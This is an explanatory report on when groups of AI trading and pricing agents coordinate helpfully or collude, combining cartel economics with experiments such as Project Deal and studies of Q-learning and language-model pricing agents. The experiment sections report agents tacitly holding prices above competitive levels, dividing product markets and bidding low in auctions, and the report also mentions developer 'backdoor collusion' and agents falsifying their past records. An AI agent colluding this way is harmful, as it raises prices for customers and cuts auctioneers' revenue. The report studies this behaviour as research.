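# How groups of AI agents coordinate on prices, standards and knowledge, and when this becomes collusion

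## Background: AI agents as traders, and the economics of groups that make their own rules

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps and acts on its own, for example by setting prices or sending offers. Firms and individuals can have agents buy, sell or bid for them. When agents with different owners deal with each other regularly, they may settle on common arrangements, such as a similar price, a shared format for orders, or a pooled record of suppliers who deliver late. Many of these arrangements save everyone trouble, but some amount to collusion, which is coordination among competitors that benefits them at the expense of customers or other outsiders.

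Human traders have long made arrangements of both kinds, and two fields of economics study them. Institutional economics studies how groups make and enforce rules for their own dealings. The economics of oligopoly, meaning markets with only a few sellers, studies when those sellers can keep prices high. Most of the vocabulary for AI agents comes from these two fields.

### What an agent does in a market

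In *The Coasean Singularity*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues describe AI agents as autonomous software that perceives, reasons and acts on behalf of a principal, the person or firm that deploys it. Unlike the user of a price-comparison site, the principal can state a goal in ordinary language and let the agent decide whom to contact, what to offer and when to stop.

In *Project Deal* (2026), Anthropic, the company that develops the AI model Claude, ran a week-long classified-ads market in which AI agents negotiated for 69 employees trading their own belongings. Claude first interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell or buy, at what prices, and how their agent should bargain. The answers became standing instructions for that person's agent, which had $100 to spend. Software then cycled at random through the agents in a chat channel, where they listed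 items, made offers and closed deals without going back to their owners for approval. In one exchange, the seller's agent suggested $75 for a ten-year-old folding bicycle, the buyer's agent brought up the repairs it needed and offered $55, and they settled at $65. The agents closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then met and exchanged the goods.

Alongside the real market, Anthropic ran three more copies of it as experiments. In two of the four runs, each participant's agent had an even chance of running on Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model, or Haiku 4.5, its smallest. For the same item, Opus sellers got $2.68 more on average and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less, when the median price was $12. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no statistically significant difference. Participants could hardly tell which model they had. They rated the fairness of their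 deals at 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku, on a scale where 4 is the balanced midpoint, and 11 of the 28 people who had each model once in the mixed runs ranked their Haiku results higher. If people do not notice that their own agent got them a poor price, customer complaints are probably an unreliable way to detect collusion that raises prices across a whole market.

The pilot used volunteers from a single company, and Anthropic did not make the marketplace especially competitive or adversarial. Personal belongings are mostly one of a kind, so few sellers can have faced a rival with the same product, let alone the same rival month after month, and a price agreement had little chance to form. The company, not the agents, made the trading rules.

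Cooperation between agents is often just teamwork. Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, offer a usable test of whether each agent can pursue its own objective even when it conflicts with the others' objectives. Profit-seeking agents in a market pass, but a planner, an executor and a reviewer that write software together fail because they serve one goal. Lee and colleagues would exclude conventional trading algorithms, which carry out a strategy that a firm programmed in advance, and they attribute any collective pattern among these algorithms to the firms. The distinction matters little to a customer who pays the resulting price, and research on collusion covers both simple pricing programs and language models.

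### Transaction costs and the rules that lower them

As a student, Coase began to wonder why firms employ managers to coordinate production if prices already do so. By 1932 he had his answer, which he describes in *The Institutional Structure of Production* (Coase, 1991): using the market is itself costly. Traders have to find partners, discover prices, negotiate, draw up and enforce contracts, inspect goods and settle disputes. Economists call the costs of doing this transaction costs. A firm survives where a manager's orders coordinate work at a lower cost than separate bargains would. If the transaction costs of a trade exceed the gain from it, the trade does not happen. Suppose a bicycle is worth $40 to its owner and $65 to a colleague. Selling it would create $25 of value, but if advertising, messaging and haggling take $30 worth of the two people's time, the owner keeps the bicycle.

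AI agents could make trading cheaper because, according to Shahidi and colleagues, they may come to learn prices, negotiate terms, write contracts and monitor compliance at very low marginal cost. But the same paper notes that this could also make some markets work worse. When a tailored job application costs almost nothing to send, for instance, employers may receive so many that it becomes harder to find the right candidate.

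*Transaction Cost Economics* (Williamson, 2009) sets out to predict which trades need more than a simple contract. Its main variable is asset specificity, the degree to which an investment loses value when its owner has to use it for something else or with another partner. A supplier that builds tooling for one customer may have started as one bidder among many, but afterwards the two depend on each other. Nobody can foresee every contingency, so their contract has gaps, and when a large disturbance arrives either side may exploit them, which Williamson calls opportunism. The parties guard against this with what he calls governance, such as longer contracts with credible commitments, private ways of settling disputes or, at the extreme, a merger. An AI agent whose software fits only one partner's order format depends on that partner in a similar way, and a format shared by many partners would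 reduce that dependence.

North (1991), in *Institutions*, defines institutions as the constraints that people devise to structure their dealings, whether formal, such as laws and property rights, or informal, such as customs and codes of conduct. This report uses the word for a set of rules, with some way of enforcing them, that shapes how people or agents deal with each other. The enforcement matters as much as the rules. North argues that cooperation is usually worthwhile when a few players meet repeatedly and know how each has behaved before, but is hard to sustain among many strangers who deal once. Long-distance trade required merchants to deal with strangers, and they came to rely on standard weights and measures, notaries, merchant courts, and bodies that could ostracise a trader who broke an agreement. The bazaars of North Africa and the Middle East lack many of these institutions.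 Weights and measures vary there, no institution collects and publishes prices, and a trader makes money by knowing more than the other party.

Groups can make their own rules without a state or a market supplying them. In *Beyond Markets and States*, Ostrom (2009) studied people who share a resource and govern it themselves. In experiments where game theory predicts that everyone will take too much, just letting the participants talk reduced overharvesting and raised their joint payoffs. She also cites large studies of irrigation systems in Nepal and forests around the world, which challenge the presumption that governments always manage such resources better than their users do. From cases like these she drew design principles for lasting self-government.

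It is uncertain how much of this applies to AI agents. Hadfield and Koh (2025) observe in *An Economy of AI Agents* that private institutions often work by keeping records of past behaviour or by forming clubs that can exclude people. Both require knowing who somebody is. AI agents have no system of legal identity and registration yet, and without robust records some may be able to erase or falsify their past. Unlike human traders, they may also be able to read each other's source code and make their own conduct depend on it. In theory, two such agents can cooperate even in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does. North's condition that the players meet repeatedly would then be unnecessary.

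### What a group can coordinate on

When sellers agree on a higher price, they profit at their customers' expense. Dividing the market has much the same effect without a common price. If one seller keeps to the north and another to the south, neither faces a rival in its own region. An outsider may find this harder to spot because the two prices can differ. Lee and colleagues cite work reporting that language-model agents divided markets in competitive market experiments without explicit instructions to do so.

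A standard is harder to judge. It is a specification of quality, format or conduct that members of a group agree to meet. Buyers gain when they can compare offers and trust a label, and careful sellers gain because they need not prove their quality to each new customer. Sellers lose if they cannot meet the specification, or can meet it only at a cost that established members do not bear. Sometimes the rule is meant to exclude sellers, as when a hygiene rule keeps bad fish off the market, but sometimes it keeps out a cheap rival whose fish is fine.

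Agents can also pool knowledge, such as which suppliers cheat or which methods work. Each member then has less to learn first-hand, but a false entry reaches all of them, and a supplier wrongly listed as a cheat may lose every customer at once. Hadfield and Koh warn that copies of the same agent can make correlated mistakes even without a pool. Sharing delivery times helps buyers, but sharing the prices that rivals plan to charge next month gives those rivals most of what they need to agree on prices.

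### Competitive price, monopoly price and the price index

Economists judge whether a price is too high by comparing it with two benchmarks. The competitive price, pN, is the Nash equilibrium price of a single round, at which no seller gains by changing its own price alone. The monopoly price, pM, maximises the sellers' joint profit.

Two sellers offer similar software subscriptions, and supplying one more costs them nothing. Each seller's sales equal 24, minus twice its own price, plus its rival's price. If the rival charges $8, a seller that charges p earns p × (32 − 2p), which is highest at p = 8. So $8 is the competitive price, because when both charge it, neither can earn more by changing only its own price. Each sells 16 subscriptions and earns $128. If instead both always charge the same price p, each earns p × (24 − p), which is highest at the monopoly price of $12. Each then earns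 $144, and total sales drop from 32 to 24. The competitive price is above cost because the products differ and some customers stay with the more expensive seller.

The price index expresses where an actual price p lies between the two:

price index = (p − pN) / (pM − pN)

The index is 0 at the competitive price ($8) and 1 at the monopoly price ($12). If both sellers charge $11, the index is (11 − 8) / (12 − 8) = 0.75.

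At $10 the index is only 0.5, yet each seller earns $140 and gets three quarters of the extra profit that collusion could bring. An experimenter who wrote the demand formula can compute the index exactly, but in a real market someone must first estimate demand and costs. A high index also does not prove that sellers are colluding. Hadfield and Koh cite work suggesting that pricing algorithms can end up charging more than the competitive price because they tried too few alternatives while learning.

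When both sellers charge $12, each can gain by undercutting the other. A seller that alone cuts its price to $9 raises its profit from $144 to $162, while the other's falls to $108. A deviation is a member's departure from the common price or rule for its own gain. A punishment is a response by other members that makes the deviation unprofitable, such as a price war, a fine or exclusion. Because the punishment comes later than the gain, how strongly it deters depends on the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much next period's profit is worth today. With a discount factor of 0.9, $100 next month is worth $90 now.

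A cartel is a group of competitors that restrains competition to share higher profits. Collusion is explicit when the members communicate an agreement to each other, and tacit when they sustain it only by watching and reacting to each other. For example, two petrol stations that match each other's price cuts within the hour may both learn that cutting gains them nothing, and keep prices high without discussing it. Competitors can also coordinate through a common third party, such as a shared software supplier, which is known as hub and spoke. Hadfield and Koh raise the possibility of "backdoor collusion", in which a developer sells agents that keep each other's prices up. Competition law has its own definitions of an agreement, which do not exactly match the economists' terms.

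### Why a cartel and a useful standard look alike

Ten seller agents might agree to ship no product with a failure rate above 1 per cent, share inspection logs, and drop any member that breaks the rule from a common directory. The same ten could agree to sell nothing below $12, share invoices, and drop violators from the same directory. The agents would agree, monitor and sanction in the same way in both cases, and small numbers, repeated dealings and good records would help both agreements equally. Ostrom's finding that talk helps groups cooperate is therefore encouraging when the participants share a forest, but worrying when they are sellers with the same customers. By making negotiation and monitoring less expensive, AI agents would lower the cost of running either arrangement.

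Detailed rules among competitors do little to prove collusion. Stock and produce exchanges are the usual textbook examples of near-perfect competition, but Coase points out that they prescribe what members may trade, when they may trade and how they settle. He calls these rules "in effect, a private law" and thinks speedy trading would be impossible without them.

Williamson saw officials mistake unfamiliar rules for anticompetitive ones. In 1966–67 he advised the head of the Antitrust Division at the US Department of Justice, which was preparing a brief against restrictions that the bicycle manufacturer Schwinn placed on its franchised dealers. Economists at the time presumed that an unusual contract was anticompetitive unless it had a physical or technical basis. Williamson doubted that the restrictions did harm and thought they might protect the integrity of the franchise system. The Supreme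 Court sided with the government but effectively reversed its decision a decade later.

The Schwinn case concerned a manufacturer and its dealers, though, and competitors who fix a price among themselves have a much weaker excuse. An observer can also make the opposite mistake and accept a harmful rule as a helpful one. For example, a group can write a quality rule with a certification fee that only its existing members can afford, and call it consumer protection. To tell helpful rules from harmful ones, an observer has to find out how a rule affects prices and quality, and whether a newcomer with a good product can still get in.

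## Why a price agreement holds or collapses

Sellers that have agreed on a high price can each gain by undercutting the others. The economist George Stigler built a theory of collusion on this incentive in *A Theory of Oligopoly* (Stigler, 1964). He assumed that sellers want to act together as a monopolist and studied what stops them.

### Agreeing, detecting and punishing

Members of a cartel usually have to agree on more than one price. Buyers differ in how much they order, how urgently they need the goods and how promptly they pay, so a cartel that charges everyone the same gives up some profit. A detailed price list earns more but takes more bargaining.

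Sellers also have to detect cheating. A seller earns more by secretly breaking the agreement than by keeping it, so it may hide a price cut in another term of the deal or blame a disobedient subordinate. Buyers make cheating harder to detect by inventing offers from rival sellers. In Stigler's account, punishment is easy because rivals who know about a price cut can match it.

If rivals have a 1 per cent chance of hearing about any single discount, their chance of hearing about at least one of n discounts is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 63 per cent for 100 discounts and 99.996 per cent for 1,000. Cheating is therefore safer with a few large buyers than with many small ones, and Stigler expected small shops to pay the cartel's price while chain stores got discounts. He also expected collusion to work especially well against governments that open sealed bids in public, because every bidder then sees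 the others' bids.

When prices stay private, a seller has to infer cheating from the customers who leave. Stigler assumed that a seller would become suspicious once its loss of customers was one standard deviation above normal, and he calculated how much business a rival could take by cheating before that point. With two sellers, 20 buyers and a 95 per cent chance that a buyer returns to its usual seller, the cheat could raise its sales by 6.9 per cent. With 400 buyers, it could raise them by only 1.5 per cent. *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2010) compares the problem to a game with a die that may be loaded. Losing 20 of 50 rounds when you expected to lose 15 could be bad luck, but losing 400 of 1,000 with the same odds almost certainly is not.

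A cartel that detects cheating poorly can still charge slightly more than the competitive price, because a small markup leaves members less to gain from undercutting each other. It can also assign each buyer to one seller, so that members have no reason to make short-run price cuts, but a competition authority can easily spot this arrangement.

### When keeping to the price pays

Matching a price cut removes the cheat's advantage from then on, but the cheat keeps what it earned before its rivals reacted. Later economists worked out when the threat of losing future profit outweighs that gain. In their simplest model, the game repeats forever, and once anyone breaks the agreement, everyone charges the competitive price from the next round on.

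Write πC for a seller's profit per round under the agreement, πD for its profit in the round in which it deviates, πN for its profit at the competitive price, and δ for the discount factor. The seller compares two sums:

keeping to the agreement: πC + δπC + δ²πC + … = πC / (1 − δ)

deviating now: πD + δπN + δ²πN + … = πD + δπN / (1 − δ)

Keeping to the agreement is at least as profitable when πC / (1 − δ) ≥ πD + δπN / (1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and collecting the terms in δ gives

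δ ≥ (πD − πC) / (πD − πN)

The two software-subscription sellers earn $144 each when both charge $12 and $128 each at the competitive price of $8. A seller that cuts to $9 alone earns $162, so the right-hand side is (162 − 144) / (162 − 128), or about 0.53. If they agree on $10 instead, each earns $140, and the best deviation is to $8.50, which earns $144.50. The threshold drops to 4.5 / 16.5, or about 0.27. Sellers too impatient to sustain the monopoly price of $12 may still sustain a price halfway between it and the competitive price, much as Stigler expected of a cartel with weak enforcement.

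The punishment has to be credible as well as painful. Returning to $8 is credible because it is the Nash equilibrium price of a single round. Sellers can also punish more harshly for a shorter time. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), a report for the European Commission, mentions a case in which shipping companies allegedly chartered "fighting ships" to compete head to head with a targeted rival's vessels. This kind of punishment costs the punishers money too, so they need a long-term reason to carry it out.

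The condition simplifies when n sellers with the same costs offer an identical product. Competition then pushes the price down to cost, so πN is zero. Under the agreement each seller gets 1/n of the joint profit, and a seller that undercuts the agreed price by a cent takes nearly all of that profit for one round. The threshold is therefore 1 − 1/n, or 0.67 for three sellers and 0.875 for eight.

Suppose the joint profit is $2,400 a month and the monthly discount factor is 0.8. With three sellers, each gets $800 a month, a stream worth 800 / (1 − 0.8) = $4,000 today. Undercutting yields $2,400 once, so the agreement holds. With eight sellers, each gets $300 a month, worth $1,500 today, so each would rather undercut and take the $2,400.

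### Speed, visible prices, numbers and inequality

A monthly discount factor of 0.8 is very low, because it corresponds to an interest rate of 25 per cent a month. At a more ordinary 10 per cent a year, the yearly discount factor is about 0.91. This is above the threshold of 0.875 for eight sellers that fix their prices for a year at a time. If they fixed prices for two years at a time, the discount factor would be 0.83, which is below the threshold. If their software repriced every five minutes, the discount factor for one interval would be about 0.9999991, which is high enough in principle to sustain an agreement among more than a million identical sellers.

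The million-seller figure shows only that impatience hardly limits collusion at this speed, and nobody should expect that many sellers to collude. In the example with eight sellers, the whole market earns about 28 cents in five minutes, so a seller that undercuts gains roughly 24 cents before the others respond and then forgoes $300 a month. Buyers can make collusion harder to sustain by making larger, less frequent purchases. Ivaldi and colleagues cite the US government, which bought vaccines in bulk so that each auction was worth more to win and sellers had to wait longer to retaliate.

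Quick repricing deters cheating only if rivals notice the price cut. Software that reads competitors' public web prices will detect a cut within minutes. If AI agents negotiate a private discount with each buyer, a rival sees only that it has lost sales, and five minutes without an order is weak evidence that someone has cut prices. In theory, collusion is therefore most concerning where software posts public prices and changes them often, and much less concerning where prices are private, however fast the software is. Published industry data can help firms detect some private discounts. Ivaldi and colleagues point out that figures for individual firms help a cartel more than totals do, and that even detailed figures may be of little use if they arrive late.

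Extra sellers raise the threshold because each seller gets a smaller share of the collusive profit, while the profit from undercutting stays the same. They probably also make it harder to agree, although Ivaldi and colleagues found little economic research on this. Possible entry raises the threshold too. If there is an even chance each round that an entrant arrives and wipes out that round's profit, the threshold for two sellers rises from 0.5 to 0.67, the same as for three sellers with no threat of entry.

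Inequality makes an agreement fragile because the agreement fails if even the most tempted member undercuts. With equal costs, a seller with a fifth of the market needs a discount factor of at least 0.8, compared with 0.5 for a seller with half. Unequal shares often reflect unequal costs, though, and then the low-cost seller may be the more tempted one. Suppose buyers will pay up to $12, one seller's unit cost is $2 and the other's is $4. If they split sales equally at $12, the low-cost seller earns $5 per unit of total demand. It could earn $10 by undercutting, and would still earn $2 in the price war that followed because it can sell at just under $4. It therefore needs a discount factor of at least (10 − 5) / (10 − 2), or 0.625, while its rival needs only 0.5. Giving the low-cost seller about 56 per cent of sales would bring both minimums to about 0.56, but sellers would find it difficult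 to arrange such a split without talking.

### Price wars when nobody cheats

In the repeated game, nobody deviates if the punishment is heavy enough, so the punishment is never used. Real cartels do have price wars, which Stigler took as evidence that members had cheated and the agreement had failed. Green and Porter (1984) offered a different explanation in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*.

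In their model, firms choose how much to produce and cannot see what the others produce. They see only the market price, which falls when a firm overproduces or when demand is weak. The firms agree on a trigger price. When the market price drops below it, they all return to competitive output for a fixed number of periods, then restrict output again. Each firm knows that the others had no reason to cheat and that weak demand caused the drop. They must still carry out the punishment, because overproducing would become profitable if low prices were excused.

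Ivaldi and colleagues give a two-seller version from the economist Jean Tirole. Suppose two sellers share $200 a month, the discount factor is 0.9, and in one month out of ten no customers appear at all. A seller with no sales cannot tell whether demand vanished or its rival undercut it, so it starts a price war in which both earn nothing. A one-month war is too short to deter cheating, but two months are enough. Each seller's expected profit, discounted to today, is then about $769, compared with $900 if they could see each other's prices. If demand vanishes in three months out of ten, the war has to last four months and expected profit drops to $363, about half of what it would be with visible prices. If demand vanishes more than half the time, no price war is long enough to deter cheating.

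Green and Porter warned that repeated price wars may be what keeps a cartel together, so a regulator who sees them should not conclude that competition is already winning. In their example, the price has a 2.5 per cent chance each week of falling below the trigger price, which produces about one ten-week price war a year. These values are close to Porter's earlier estimates for American rail freight in the 1880s.

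The railways support Green and Porter's model less than they appear to, because Rotemberg and Saloner also cite them as evidence for a rival theory. In that theory, the temptation to undercut is often greatest when demand is high, so a cartel lowers its price in booms. Green and Porter considered the direct applicability of their model "severely limited". It requires a stable industry in which firms know each other's costs and compete only on quantity. They also thought it natural to assume that such a complicated scheme would begin with an explicit agreement, although a tacit one was logically possible. Pricing software could easily follow a trigger rule once somebody had written it, but independent sellers would still need to arrive at compatible rules.

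### How long real cartels last and what ends them

*What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) reviewed studies of explicit cartels among private firms, some legal and some prosecuted. The cartels lasted about five years on average, and the averages in the large samples ranged from 3.7 to 10 years. Many collapsed within a year, others lasted between five and ten years, and a few lasted for decades. Among 42 international cartels prosecuted in the 1990s, about twice as many lasted four to six years as lasted only one.

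Such samples are not random, because prosecutors miss some cartels and historians prefer those that left good records. Start and end dates are also uncertain. A cartel may have an agreement for years without affecting prices, and a price war may mark either the cartel's end or a punishment for cheating that the cartel survives.

Cartels end for different reasons than Stigler's theory suggests. In case studies of 19 industries, the entry of new competitors was the main reason that just over a third of cartel episodes ended. Bargaining problems, such as disputes over how to divide sales after conditions changed, ended about a quarter. The world wars ended 15 per cent and legal action a little over 10 per cent. Only three episodes, fewer than one in ten, ended because of cheating. In larger samples, which count cheating and disagreement together, the two account for between 24 and 59 per cent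 of breakdowns.

Many successful cartels invested heavily in preventing cheating, so these figures do not show that it is unimportant. The American Sugar Institute acted as a court where an accused firm could prove its innocence, and members mostly ignored or matched violations without starting a price war. Members of an international bromine agreement negotiated side payments after a violation, but the threat of punishment still mattered to them. When war stopped the German bromine producers from exporting, and so from retaliating, the US company Dow began selling in the regions the agreement had reserved for them.

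Levenstein and Suslow conclude that a price war is rarely a sign of a cartel's success. Their later study of international cartels, *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (2011), found that cartels which retaliated against perceived cheating were more likely to collapse without intervention by the authorities. Part of this link may run the other way, since a cartel already in trouble has more cheating to punish. Cartels that had planned how to compensate members when demand shifted were less likely to break up. The study also at least partly supports the theory on patience, since changes in individual firms' discount rates affected how long cartels lasted, but market interest rates did not.

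The threshold of 1 − 1/n, which rises with the number of sellers, fits the evidence less well. One study of US cases in the 2006 review found that 52 per cent of cartels with ten or fewer members lasted at least six years, compared with 64 per cent of larger ones. Davies and Olczak report that prosecuted cartels average six members, often of very unequal size. Selection may explain much of this, because two or three similar sellers may keep prices high without meeting and so never enter a sample of explicit cartels. Larger groups tend to rely on trade associations, which may make them easier to catch.

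For software agents, the reasons cartels ended matter more than how long they lasted on average. A program that sees every public price within minutes makes secret price cuts nearly impossible, but such cuts ended few of the cartels in the case studies. The program does not by itself keep out new competitors. Agents that can renegotiate easily might adjust an agreement better than human managers when costs or demand change, and bargaining problems ended far more of those cartels than cheating did.

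### Why the condition does not predict collusion

When the discount factor is above the threshold, a high price can last if every seller expects the others to keep to it and to punish deviations, but sellers may never come to expect this. With a discount factor of 0.9, the two subscription sellers could sustain $12, $10 or the competitive price of $8 for ever. If sellers are patient enough, any joint profit between zero and the monopoly profit can be an equilibrium, a result game theorists call the folk theorem.

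The condition is better at ruling out collusion than at predicting it. If a seller's discount factor is too low for a given price and punishment, the agreement will fail. If it is high enough, the sellers still need a way to arrive at one of the many prices that would hold. They might talk, copy an old price list or follow a market leader. Ivaldi and colleagues note that even sellers who can watch each other perfectly may struggle to agree tacitly on what counts as cheating, such as whether a Christmas promotion is a price cut. When software reprices every few minutes, sellers in nearly every market with public prices have a high enough discount factor, so the condition does little to predict which of those markets will see high prices. Only experiments and market data can show whether pricing programs reach a high price without talking.

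## Pricing agents that do not communicate

In a typical experiment, several pricing agents compete in a simulated market where each can see its rivals' past prices but cannot send messages.

### Programs that learn by trial and error

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) built the market that most later experiments reuse, in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. Two sellers each pay $1 to supply a unit. Every buyer picks one of the two products or buys nothing, and seller 1's share of the buyers is

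share₁ = e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / (e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1)

With 100 buyers, the competitive price is about $1.47 and gives each seller a profit of $22.29 a round. The monopoly price is about $1.92 and gives each $33.75. If only one seller cuts its price from $1.92 to $1.66, it earns about $41 that round. Under the repeated-game condition, the sellers can sustain the monopoly price if their discount factor is at least 0.39. Calvano and colleagues set it at 0.95, so the sellers are patient enough to do so.

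The sellers were Q-learning programs. A Q-learning program keeps a table with a row for every pair of prices that the two sellers might have charged last round, and a column for every price it could charge now. Each entry Q(s, p) estimates the discounted profit from charging p in situation s. After each round the program updates the entry it has just used:

new Q(s, p) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, p) + α × (this round's profit + δ × best entry in the next row)

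The learning rate α determines how far each round moves the estimate. With α = 0.15 and δ = 0.95, an old entry of 5.0, a profit of 0.30 and a best next entry of 6.0 give a new entry of 0.85 × 5.0 + 0.15 × (0.30 + 5.70) = 5.15. The program usually charges the price with the highest entry in its row. It sometimes tries a random price instead, but less often as training goes on.

Nobody told these programs to cooperate, yet their prices and profits ended up above the competitive level. When the experimenters forced one program to cut its price, the other responded with lower prices, and both then raised their prices back to the earlier level. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) likens this to a reward-and-punishment scheme in which the punishment fades over several rounds. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026) examines a separate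 question for Q-learning agents, which is whether the punishment is what keeps prices high.

Pricing programs learn to collude very slowly. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) points out that a program cannot learn to collude while its rival still prices at random, because a random rival does not punish anything. Calvano and colleagues counted learning as complete only when a program's preferred price in every situation had not changed for 100,000 rounds. A shop that changed its price once a day would need 274 years for that check alone. Software that repriced every five minutes would need about 11 months, during which costs, demand and rivals would have to stay the same.

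The 2025 review *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* found little evidence that Q-learning is widely used to set real prices, and it cites work in which Q-learning programs that explored enough did not collude. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* reports that some more advanced algorithms reached collusive prices far sooner than Q-learning in the same market, though only in a subset of runs.

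### Language models told to maximise profit

Language models do not need the long training, because they have already learned something about prices and competition from text. Fish and colleagues had two of them set prices in Calvano's market for 300 rounds. The main runs, from December 2023 and January 2024, used GPT-4, which is now several generations old.

In each round, the software sends each agent a prompt containing its instructions, its cost per unit, a price above which no customer would buy, and up to 100 rounds of history, with both sellers' prices and the agent's own sales and profit. The model has no memory between rounds, so the agent also gets two short files that it wrote in the previous round, one for plans and one for insights. It then writes its reasoning, updates both files and sets a price. The agent never sees the demand formula, and nothing in the prompt reveals that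 the competitor is also a computer program.

Fish and colleagues tried two wordings of the instructions. Both made the user's long-run profit the top priority and encouraged the agent to explore different strategies. The first also told the agent not to "take actions which undermine profitability". The second added that pricing below the competitor typically leads to more sales.

Both wordings, tested in 21 runs each, led to prices above the competitive level. With the second wording, the average price in the last 50 rounds was $1.69, a price index of about 0.5, and each seller earned $28.62. With the first, prices were significantly higher, in some runs above the monopoly price, and total profits came close to a monopolist's. When Fish and colleagues asked whether undercutting a competitor typically leads to more sales, agents given either wording answered yes 20 times out of 20, so the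 second wording seems to have lowered prices by drawing the agents' attention to undercutting rather than by telling them something new.

The agents' written plans suggest one reason for the high prices. In most of the plans that mentioned a price war, the agent aimed to avoid one. An agent's stated reasons may not be its real ones, so Fish and colleagues rewound the runs to an early round, replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and had it set its price again. Prices rose by about 5 per cent of the monopoly markup. Sentences about undercutting lowered them by about as much. Both effects are real but small, so fear of a price war explains only part of the high prices.

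Fish and colleagues tried to make the agents less patient by adding to the second wording that profit received sooner is always preferable to profit received later. Economic theory predicts that less patient agents will set lower prices, but the average price barely moved, from $1.689 to $1.685, and the agents' plans mentioned price wars 1.7 times as often. Talking about the future, even to play it down, may have made the agents think about it more.

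Prices also stayed high after two years of progress in language models. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues reran the first wording with GPT-5.2 at a high reasoning setting. The average price was $1.79, a price index of 0.71. The average profit was $27.19, but two sellers both charging $1.79 would earn about $32 each. In some runs, the prices were probably too high, or too far apart, for the sellers to profit well.

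Agents that bid in auctions can also avoid competing, which lowers the auctioneer's revenue. Fish and colleagues had two GPT-4 agents bid repeatedly for an item worth the same to both, where the higher bidder wins and pays its own bid. In a single round, competition should push both bids up to the full value, leaving the bidders no profit. When told that lower bids mean lower payments, the agents often bid well below the value, and each earned 11.5 per cent of it per auction on average. For an item worth $100, the auctioneer would collect about $77. When told instead that higher bids win more often, the agents bid close to the full value and earned 0.6 per cent each. There were only 12 runs with each wording, but changing one seemingly harmless piece of advice removed nearly all of the agents' profit.

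### Dividing the products between them

Sellers can also avoid competing by dividing products between them. Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, tested this in a Cournot game, where firms choose how much to produce and the market then sets the price. Two firms could each make two products, one at a cost of $40 a unit and the other at $50. The price of a product was 100 minus half the total quantity.

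If the firms compete in both products, each product sells for about $63 and each firm earns about $1,444 a round. If each firm acts as a monopolist in the product it can make more cheaply and stops making the other, the price rises to $70 and each earns $1,800. Either firm could then gain $200 for a round by re-entering the other's market.

Agents running on the same model played 50 rounds without knowing how many there would be. They could see the last 15 rounds and kept notes for themselves, as in the experiments of Fish and colleagues. In a run that Lin and colleagues present as representative of GPT-4.1, each firm became the only producer of one product and never returned to the other. Consumer surplus, the amount by which buyers value the goods above what they pay, fell to about 73 per cent of its competitive level. A perfect division of the market at the monopoly price would have reduced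 it to 67 per cent.

Some of this specialisation is useful, because each product ends up with the firm that makes it more cheaply. Buyers lose much more than society as a whole does, since most of their loss becomes the firms' profit. But cost savings cannot fully explain the specialisation, because the agents also divided the market in a run where the costs were $49 and $50 and specialising saved almost nothing. Of the six models Lin and colleagues tested, many divided the products, but only a few also held back output enough to hurt buyers. An authority that looked only at market shares would therefore treat some harmless cases as collusion.

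### More sellers and unequal sellers

All of these experiments had two sellers, and in most of them both sellers used the same model and instructions. Real competitors differ, and Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* that these differences make collusion fragile. They ran an open-source DeepSeek model with 32 billion parameters in Calvano's market, with ten runs of up to 1,000 rounds for each condition. Two patient agents, whose prompts gave a discount factor of 0.95, settled at $1.80, 22 per cent above the competitive price. Two agents with a discount factor of 0, which gives future rounds no weight, settled at the competitive price.

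The price lift was 22 per cent with two patient agents, zero with two impatient ones, and 10 per cent with one of each. Keppo and colleagues conclude that diversity in time horizons itself disrupts coordination. Their results do not show this, because the lift for the mixed pair is about the average of the other two.

In a further experiment, both agents were patient but only one could see its rival's past prices. The lift fell to 7 per cent. Theory predicts a drop, because a seller that cannot see a price cut cannot punish it. If the rival notices a cut with probability ρ, the threshold for the discount factor becomes

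δ ≥ (πD − πC) / (πD − πC + ρ(πC − πN))

The two software-subscription sellers earn $144 each at $12 and $128 each at $8, and one that drops to $8 alone earns $160. The threshold is 16 / (16 + 16) = 0.5 if the rival always notices a cut, and 16 / (16 + 3.2) = 0.83 if it notices one in five. In the run that Keppo and colleagues describe in detail, the agent without data stayed at $1.60 whatever happened, and the agent with data inferred this and charged $1.55. They did not test two agents that both lacked data, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of unequal data from the effect of having less data.

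They repeated these tests with the closed-source model GPT-5-mini, with five runs per condition. Inequality again lowered prices, but from a much higher level. Two patient agents charged $2.31, a patient and an impatient one $2.00, and two with unequal data $2.09. All three prices are above the monopoly price of $1.92, so customers would benefit little from this kind of fragility.

Adding sellers also seemed to break up collusion. Keppo and colleagues report lifts of 36 per cent with three sellers, 11 per cent with four and 3 per cent with five. They measured all of these against $1.47, however, which is the competitive price with two sellers. With more sellers, the same demand formula gives a lower competitive price and a higher monopoly price:

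| Sellers | Competitive price | Monopoly price | Price in Keppo and colleagues | Price index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.47 | $1.92 | $1.80 | 0.73 |
| 3 | $1.37 | $2.00 | $2.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | $1.33 | $2.05 | $1.63 | 0.42 |
| 5 | $1.31 | $2.10 | $1.51 | 0.26 |

With four sellers, prices were about 23 per cent above the correct competitive price, and with five they were about 15 per cent above it. Prices in the five-seller markets never settled, so that figure uses the lowest price any seller charged in the last round, and the average was probably higher. With three sellers, the price was exactly the monopoly price of $2.00. That may be luck, because three agents could easily pick such a round number independently.

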